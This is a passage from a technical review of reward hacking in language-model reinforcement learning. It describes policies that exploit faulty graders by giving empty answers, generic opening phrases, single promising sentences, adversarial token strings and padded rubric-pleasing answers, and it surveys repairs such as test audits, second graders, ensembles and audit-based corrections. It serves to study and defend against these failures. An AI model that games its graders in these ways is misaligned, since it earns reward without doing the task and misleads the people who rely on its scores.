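This is good evidence that a learned grader can resist exploitation, but weaker evidence that the discriminative format is the reason. General-verifier is generative and accepted many fake answers, yet it improved on the rules with all three datasets. The model without fine-tuning accepted 23.6% of answers made of empty symbols, and the policy did not exploit that either. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to discover the flaw, but the same starting policy learned to use such symbols against the fine-tuned version, which accepted 29.5% of them in the test.

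Chance may explain part of the difference. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs that used the same mathematics task and the same yes-or-no judge. In five of them the policy collapsed, mostly into empty answers that became permanent within about 170 steps. A single stable run is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this weakness when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*). The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of them became the same generic opening phrase, with no solution after it.

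Zhao and colleagues tested judges with ten responses that contain no answer, such as a blank, a punctuation mark or a phrase announcing a solution. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses on average and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%, while GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and o1 accepted 6.0%. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than medium-sized ones. These judges are older than today's strongest models, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

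These errors are unusually broad because the same empty response can earn a reward on thousands of questions. A string matcher would reject it on all of them unless a reference answer was blank or there was a bug. The empty response is also easier to write than a solution, so rewarding correct answers does little to stop the policy from using it once the policy finds it.

The error rate depends on the prompt and the questions as well as on the judge. Huang and colleagues found that the same Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4% of answers made of empty symbols in their mathematics test. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out of the judge's prompt greatly reduced the problem. This complicates Huang and colleagues' comparison, because their fine-tuned verifier received the question but the original model did not. The original model's prompt also told it to reject nonsense. These differences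 may account for some of the vulnerability they attribute to fine-tuning, though not all of it, since general-verifier also received the question and still trained well.

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepts some empty responses. The reference curve in Huang and colleagues' runs relies on GPT-4o's verdicts, so it may understate how far the policy's true reward had fallen.

### Scores for each step of reasoning

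A process reward model is a learned grader that scores each step of a solution, usually without a reference answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on AIME 2024 problems using only these scores as the reward. With a process reward model from Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With a process reward model from Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to write only a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step.

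The Qwen model checks a solution for its first mistake, and the solution's reward is the lowest score of any step. A response with no mathematics has no mathematical step that could receive a low score. The model correctly found no mistake in the sentence, so the flaw lies partly in the programmed rule that combines the scores.

The Skywork policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of its reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so rewording removed 43% of the gain from training. Rewording ordinary solutions had changed a larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. A bias that is very small in ordinary text can apparently become large in text that a policy has optimised. The other 57% of the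 gain remained, but the policy's low accuracy shows that little of it reflected correct answers.

Deliberate attacks would have made the Qwen model look more robust than it was. Tiwari and colleagues searched for token sequences that raise the scores of flawed solutions. A 100-token sequence raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.237 to 0.954, but the search failed against the Qwen model. Yet the policy exploited the Qwen model more completely than the Skywork model. The search did not reveal this weakness because it could only add tokens to an existing solution, while the policy could leave the solution out.

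These runs do not show that a rule-based reward would have produced a better policy. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and a policy that solves almost none of them would seldom earn any reward from an answer checker. A policy trained with the checker would probably have stayed near zero too, but it would not have received a perfect score for promising an answer and giving none.

### Wrong verdicts and incomplete rubrics

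For open-ended tasks, developers often have a language model check each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. It can be wrong because the grader marks an unmet criterion as met or because the rubric omits something that matters.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. They used the same prompts, rubrics and training settings for both graders, and three stronger models from different companies as a reference panel.

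Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training grader the whole panel rejected, weighted by importance. The middle columns of the table come from a test before training and show shares of all verdicts. ρ₊ is a share of unmet criteria only, so it must be higher than the figure in the first of those columns.

| Grader and subject | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected | New credits that the panel rejected |
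|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15% to 21%, no rise |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19% to 28%, no rise |

The rising share of wrong credits under the weak grader does not by itself prove that the policy learned to exploit the grader. The share can also rise because the policy has stopped improving. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong at first, and the genuine ones later fall from 61 to 21 while the wrong ones stay at 39, the wrong share rises to 65%. Other evidence makes exploitation more likely. The weak grader's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain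 by step 450. With the strong grader, the score was still rising at the end.

The weak grader wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the two made nearly the same types of mistake. Both credited a criterion when the response met only one of its parts, inferred claims that the response never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, so the policy seems to have triggered more of the grader's ordinary errors rather than a new kind.

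Training with a stronger grader did not fix the rubric's flaws. Judges using the rubric preferred the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

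This may be because criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those that check truth or penalise unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. With these weights, a policy can raise its reward by writing longer answers with more claims, even if more of those claims are false. HealthBench cannot rule out this problem, because most of its criteria also reward including something.

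The evidence on rubric design is correlational, and no humans judged overall quality. The model judges that worked without a rubric may have disliked long answers for reasons that patients or doctors would not share. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Still, the stronger grader roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and reduced it by more in science, so wrong verdicts and incomplete rubrics both seem to have contributed to the loss.

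Programmatic verifiers, like learned graders, can omit a requirement or misjudge whether a response meets one. A missing test or a mistranslated theorem omits a requirement, much as an incomplete rubric does, even if the program makes no mistake. Replacing a learned grader with a program removes the learned grader's mistaken judgements, but it does not supply the missing requirements.

### Is "programmatic or learned" the right division?

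Learned graders can give different results on the same task, which suggests that the kind of grader alone does not determine the outcome. In Huang and colleagues' runs on WebInstruct-Verified, the two learned verifiers produced policies 9.1 points apart, one 3.6 points above the rule-based baseline and the other 5.5 below. Both verifiers were small generative language models that judged only answers the rules had rejected. The table adds the earlier evidence.

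| Grader | Policies exploited it | No sign that exploitation grew |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic | Puzzle checker that tests only labels; test that the policy can edit | Rule-based mathematics checker; MBPP's weak tests |
| Learned | Fine-tuned 1.5B verifier; Qwen2.5-72B judge; both process reward models; GPT-4o-mini with rubrics | xVerify-3B; general-verifier; GPT-OSS-120B with rubrics |

Every cell has entries, including the weak MBPP tests that Zhang studied, so neither kind of grader is always safe or always exploitable. Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error's harm depends on whether the policy can find and reproduce it, and that replacing rules with judges is dangerous only if the policy can trigger the judge's false positives.

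That conclusion fits the evidence, but it is circular if "exploitable" just means that a policy did exploit the error. It is useful only if exploitability is defined by something measurable beforehand, such as the initial frequency and conditional advantage that Egashira and colleagues measured for artificial triggers. Huang and colleagues did not report how often their policy answered with a single symbol before training, so their results are not a direct test of the explanation.

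*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to a test by adding known biases to language-model judges. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit. All the graders were language-model judges, so the kind of grader cannot explain these differences.

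Knowing whether a grader is programmatic or learned is still useful before anyone has measured how exploitable it is. A developer can read an answer matcher's code and list most of the conditions under which it accepts a response, but nobody can do this with a language model's weights. A learned grader therefore deserves more suspicion at first, but knowing the type of grader is a poor substitute for checking which of the policy's actual responses it wrongly accepts.

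## Repairs for errors that policies can exploit

Correcting for flip rates does not help when a policy can trigger an error, because the correction also increases the reward for the exploit. No one can tell from the training record which accepted responses are wrong, so a repair must add information missing from the grader's verdicts. Repairs differ mainly in the source of that information and in how many errors each piece fixes.

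### Finding and fixing weak test suites

A missing test usually affects one task, so a developer can add it without changing any other reward. Finding the weak test suites among hundreds is harder. Zhang sampled 16 programs per MBPP task from the untrained model, and these samples can be used to audit the suites. Among the programs that pass a task's original tests, the share that fail the larger generated suite is the task's leakiness. The audit takes one round of sampling, but it requires a stronger suite for comparison.

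On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the stronger tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks. Leakiness predicted false rewards almost as well after Zhang controlled for task difficulty (rank correlation 0.79). Leakiness scores from different model families correlated at 0.69 to 0.75, so an audit with one model is partly valid for another.

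The false rewards were concentrated in a few tasks. Zhang calculates that repairing 18 of the 250 suites would remove about half of the false rewards. No training run has tested that partial repair, and the calculation ranks tasks by their false rewards during training, which an earlier audit predicts only approximately. Some of the 18 rank high because the stronger tests are faulty, so a developer would have to check both suites. Replacing all 250 suites, as in the hardened arm, made the reward a better measure of ability but did not clearly produce a better policy.

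Sixteen samples can easily miss a rare shortcut. If a shortcut appears in 1% of the policy's programs, the audit has a 15% chance of including an example. Programs written during training later exposed false positives on 74 tasks that the first audit had rated clean. Repeating the audit on those programs takes little extra work and could catch a shortcut that the policy adopts after the first audit, provided the stronger tests detect it.

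Language models can write the missing tests cheaply, but many of their tests reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi report that Rajan's repair loop, which checked its tests by running them, repaired 9 of 11 vulnerable coding tasks for $3.60. The loop was evaluated on a fixed set of patches, and no policy was trained on the repaired tasks. Gupta and Joshi also report that hardening the graders in an agent benchmark reduced the exploit rate of already trained models from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. The only remedy they found to work for wrong reference answers was checking the answers again, which takes expert time.

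### Closing a shortcut on every task

An invariance test changes a task in a way that should not affect a correct answer, then checks whether the answer still passes. One example, Helff and colleagues' renaming of trains, kept the policy from exploiting the puzzle checker in their one training run with it. The test adds little computation because the checker only has to check the same answer again, and a single rule covers every puzzle. But someone has to find a suitable change for each kind of task. Renaming variables, for example, would not expose a program that mishandles an empty list.

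If developers know the shortcut but cannot repair the check, they can look for signs of it in the policy's activations. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used contrasting pairs of sentences to find an activation direction associated with the shortcut. During training, the researchers reduced the advantage of responses that scored high on that direction. Phi-4-mini's cheating rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The method requires access to the model's activations, and the study covered only one exploit.

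### A second grader for rejected answers

Answer matchers reject many correct answers but accept few wrong ones, so checking only their rejections catches most of their errors. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *TinyV*, to check these rejections. It receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and returns true or false. Larger models labelled its 159,000 training examples, which included real answers that the rule-based checker had rejected and synthetic variants of correct answers. Running TinyV on rejections adds about 6% to training time.

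The extra acceptances matter most early in training. At that stage, the rule-based checker found no correct response to 50% of prompts, compared with 35% for larger models. For the other 15% of prompts, the responses included correct answers, but the rule-based checker rejected them all, so GRPO received no signal.

Xu and colleagues trained two policies on 5,000 questions prone to this error. TinyV raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions whose answers are hard to check, where the two policies improved by 10.0 and 6.4 points. The average gains on the other three benchmarks were 0.2 and 1.6 points.

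A second grader that checks only the answers the rules reject can add false positives but cannot remove them. Suppose the rules reject 15% of correct answers and accept no wrong ones. If the second grader accepts 80% of the wrongly rejected answers and 5% of the wrong answers, the false-negative rate ρ₋ falls to 3%, the false-positive rate ρ₊ rises to 5%, and J improves from 0.85 to 0.92. But if a common trigger causes the second grader to accept those wrong answers, the policy may learn to produce that trigger, as happened with the fine-tuned verifier that Huang and colleagues tested. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported.

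### Limiting what the second grader can change

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combine a rule-based checker with a reward model in a way that limits the reward model's influence. Their method, HERO, first uses the rules to divide the responses to a prompt into accepted and rejected. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's scores to a value u between 0 and 1. The reward is then

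−α + 2αu for a rejected response, and 1 − β + 2βu for an accepted one.

With α and β both set to 0.05, rejected responses receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected response therefore always ranks below an accepted one, however high the reward model scores it.

This limit offers less protection when the rules reject every response. Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns small differences into full-sized advantages. If eight rejected responses have evenly spaced scores, the best one has a reward of 0.05 but an advantage of +1.53. The policy can then learn from prompts on which the rules give no signal, but what it learns depends only on the reward model. Gupta and Joshi report that a related design, which used a process reward model only when all responses failed, avoided the exploitation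 that occurred when such a model supplied the whole reward.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 mathematics problems. Each cell gives average accuracy first on benchmarks with easy-to-check answers, then on those with hard-to-check answers.

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Rules alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4%, 54.6% | 58.3%, 57.1% | 62.0%, 66.3% |
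| Hard to check | 55.1%, 53.7% | 47.4%, 54.2% | 56.8%, 56.5% |
| Both | 55.1%, 54.0% | 56.1%, 58.9% | 58.8%, 64.1% |

HERO had the best averages in every row and with a second base model. It improved least when the training answers were hard to check, probably because the rules then accept few responses. Its main drawback is that it runs a seven-billion-parameter reward model on every response.

HERO multiplies all rewards for a prompt by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the reward model's scores vary more. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation would cancel this weight, yet adding the weight raised accuracy on hard-to-check problems from 69.4% to 73.2%. Either the training omitted the division, in which case rewards stay small in groups where every response was rejected, or chance alone can produce a difference of almost 4 points.

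A reward model's measured error rate may depend on the wrong answers used to test it. Tao and colleagues tested AceMath-7B-RM with a strict cut-off on 750 answers from three language models, and it rejected 37.6% of correct answers and accepted 18.1% of wrong ones. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated its false-positive rate at only 2.0%, probably because the altered numbers in their wrong answers are easier to recognise than models' real mistakes.

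### Patching a learned grader

Adding a test or an accepted notation to a programmatic verifier changes only the verdicts that depend on it, and a developer can confirm the change by running known correct and wrong answers. A learned grader's weights contain no separate entry for each error. Further training can make the grader reject a known exploit, but similar exploits may still work.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers searched for short strings that a judge wrongly accepted, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. A new search still found strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The study tested one pairing of policy and judge. Zhao and colleagues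 trained a judge on truncated responses labelled as wrong, which reduced how often it accepted empty answers to 0.1%, but they tested that judge only on fixed outputs.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by averaging their scores or taking the lowest, so that an error in one model matters less. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Errors that the models share remain. Suppose five reward models trained on the same labels all give jargon a bonus of 0.18 points, and each also makes independent errors. Averaging cuts the standard deviation of the independent errors by more than half, but the bonus stays at 0.18. Taking the lowest score also keeps the bonus, because the bonus raises all five scores equally.

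Newer evidence suggests that language-model judges share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent votes. The formula used earlier for clustered verifier errors then gives a correlation of about 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3 independent votes. Methods that account for the correlation have had mixed results. One beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but in another study aggregation closed at most 11% of the gap between correlated and independent voting. Neither study trained a policy. Running every judge on every response is also expensive.

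### How correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers can also remove a known bias from the reward, such as a preference for long answers. They estimate how the reward r̃ depends on length φ in a fixed set of responses, then subtract that dependence. If the estimate is g points per unit of length, the corrected reward is r̃ − gφ. In the fixed set, the corrected reward has no estimated dependence on length, and its dependence on other features is unchanged. After training, the policy writes different responses, and both of these statements may be false for them.

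*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth et al., May 2026) shows that such a correction can push a policy towards a different bias. In the length-penalty GRPO runs mentioned earlier, Lamparth and colleagues subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in a response, with four runs at each of three values of λ. The table compares no penalty with the largest penalty.

| Measure after training | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
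|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance of stating more confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success. Sycophancy did not change significantly either.

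A loss of hedging could explain the shift. At λ = 8, the correction subtracts 0.8 points for a ten-token hedge, in addition to anything the reward model deducts for uncertainty. Before the correction, any bonus for length would have partly offset the reward model's deduction. Afterwards, both terms favour a short, confident answer.

Other causes are possible. Shorter responses leave less room for reasoning, which could lower accuracy even if the reward model had no preference for confidence. The penalty may also simply have been too strong, since it made responses shorter than they were before training. Applying the same penalty to a reward model without a confidence bias would help separate these causes.

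Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by their effect on the policy. A fully successful correction raises true quality without changing other unwanted features. In bias substitution, quality does not improve and another unwanted feature changes. In overcorrection, quality falls but no other unwanted feature changes.

### Why fixed outputs cannot certify the correction

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test cannot distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if it includes the true reward of every response, because it does not show what a policy will write after optimisation. They construct four starting policies and apply the same reward model and correction to each. All test results are identical, but training leads to different outcomes because the starting policies differ.

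A correction for a feature such as length can also look better than it is when it is fitted across different questions. Suppose answers to essay questions average 400 words and 4 points, and answers to factual questions average 100 words and 1 point. Within each question, length has no effect on the score. A line fitted to all the answers still rises by 1 point per 100 words. Subtracting this trend from the scores removes the overall correlation but introduces a penalty of 1 point per 100 words among answers to the same question, which are the answers GRPO compares.

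Lamparth and colleagues found a pattern of this kind when they retested a published length correction on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of the overall correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. When the corrected models were used for best-of-n selection, a length-adjusted measure of quality fell in two cases and rose in two others, and in one case accuracy on grade-school mathematics dropped by 3.6 points. A different correction, by Fein and colleagues, improved results for four of the five reward models, so removing a bias can be worthwhile.

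Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a correction by optimising at least two starting policies, using best-of-n or a short training run, and measuring true quality along with length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed came with all the evidence needed to show success. Twelve reported better quality after optimisation but did not track the other unwanted features.

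Even that check covers only the features on the list. Unwanted features are often correlated, so changing the reward for one can affect others. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those that sided with the person were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage agreement as well as confidence, although it did not measurably do so in the GRPO runs. Correcting several features together addresses the known correlations, but the policy can still exploit unmeasured features.

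### What a KL penalty adds

A KL penalty discourages every change from the starting policy, whether it improves the response or exploits an error. It takes little computation because it needs only the starting model's probabilities for each response, but it does little to reduce behaviors that were already common. Stated confidence still rose in the GRPO runs with a length penalty, which also included a KL penalty.

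The limits that Moya and colleagues proved for training records also apply to such constraints. In their small simulations, accepted errors became more common under another constraint, a penalty on large gradients, as they did under ordinary training.

### Occasional access to a true verifier

Some tasks have a reliable verifier that is too expensive to use on every response. Egashira and colleagues tested whether using this true verifier on some training steps could counter a faulty one. When they used it on every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. The run that would have collapsed still did so, but more slowly, and preventing the collapse required the true verifier on every second step.

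This difference fits the triggers' effects on accuracy. The policy can satisfy both verifiers while using a trigger like "Certainly", but a trigger like "python" puts the verifiers in conflict, and nine steps with the faulty verifier outweigh one step with the true verifier.

In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger, and the faulty verifier eventually accepted almost everything. Steps scored by the faulty verifier then gave no training signal, so the policy learned only from steps scored by the true verifier. At 256 responses per step, a 500-step run needs 12,800 true verdicts on the sparser schedule and 64,000 on the denser one. A program could provide these verdicts for arithmetic, but for most tasks that need this method, they would come from people or an expensive model.

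Targeting particular problems for labeling may reduce the number of true labels needed. Gupta and Joshi describe training in which a policy earned reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. True labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues use true verdicts to change the direction of each training update. Their method, projected audit correction, works as follows.

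1. The verifier grades the policy's responses, and the algorithm computes g, the change in the weights that raises the acceptance rate fastest.
2. A trusted grader audits some of the accepted responses and labels each one correct or wrong.
3. The algorithm computes h, the change in the weights that raises the probability of the audited wrong responses fastest. Moving against h makes those responses less likely.
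4. It removes from h any part that points along g, leaving h⊥ = h − (g·h/|g|²)g.
5. It updates the weights in the direction g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

The fourth step protects correct responses. Because h⊥ is orthogonal to g, a small move along h⊥ leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. If the verifier accepts every correct response, accepted responses consist only of correct ones and hacks, so when the correction lowers the probability of hacks, it raises the probability of correct responses by the same amount.

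The table shows how fast each probability changes at λ = 5 for a policy with two weights, where g = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.4), assuming the audit finds every hack.

| Update | Hacks | Correct responses | All accepted responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward alone | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| With h subtracted directly | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| With h⊥ subtracted | −0.2 | +1.2 | +1.0 |

Subtracting h without projection suppresses hacks but stops progress on the task. The projected correction suppresses hacks while correct responses become more common. If the correction is too weak (λ below 3.75 in this example), hacks still increase. The correction also fails if h points exactly along g, because the projection then removes all of h.

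The guarantee holds for very small steps, assumes no false negatives and requires the audits to cover every hack the policy produces. Moya and colleagues note that partial audits can work if the audited hacks give nearly the same direction as the full set would.

In a test using GRPO training on the digit-replacement task, the policy could earn reward by copying a hint. The correction raised the share of correct test responses from 2.2% to 97.2% when the trusted grader audited every accepted response, and to 95.2% when it audited a random quarter of them. The second result is more useful, because a developer who audits every accepted response could train directly on the true verdicts. Auditing a quarter still requires many audits, since nearly all responses are accepted by the end of training.

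Partial auditing probably worked so well because the hacks were alike. They all copied the hint, so making the audited ones less likely also made the others less likely. Wrong programs that pass weak MBPP tests have little in common, so auditing one would reveal less about the others. The method therefore seems best suited to errors that recur across many tasks, which are also the errors a policy learns most easily.

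### Matching the repair to the error

Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that have tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. No method has been shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. The table's pairings of methods with errors are therefore partly inferred from how the errors arise. NCAR and NAR errors are random, while NNAR errors depend on the prompt or response.

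| Noise model | Reward type | Method | Main cost | Tested in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCAR or NAR | Verifier with random verdicts | Flip-rate correction | Estimating error rates | Yes |
| NCAR | Preference labels for a reward model | Robust loss | Estimating the flip rate | Yes |
| NNAR, one task: missing test | Test suite | Audit and repair the suite | Sampling and stronger tests | Only with all suites replaced |
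| NNAR, one task: wrong reference | Answer matcher or test suite | Check the reference again | Expert time | Yes |
| NNAR, many tasks: rejected notation | Answer matcher | Second grader for rejections | About 6% more time with TinyV | Yes |
| NNAR, many tasks: known shortcut | Programmatic verifier | Invariance test | Designing a test for the task | Yes, in one run |
| NNAR, many tasks: known trigger | Learned grader | Fine-tune the grader to reject it | Repeated searches for new triggers | Yes, for one policy and judge |
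| NNAR, errors that differ between graders | Learned grader | Ensemble | Running several models | Not for the newer judge panels |
| NNAR, many tasks: bias towards one feature | Learned reward model | Remove the bias, then check other features | Optimising policies to test the result | Yes, for a length penalty |
| NNAR, many tasks: unknown trigger | Either | True verifier on some steps, or projected audit correction | True verdicts on 10% to 50% of steps, or on a quarter of accepted responses | Yes, on small artificial tasks |
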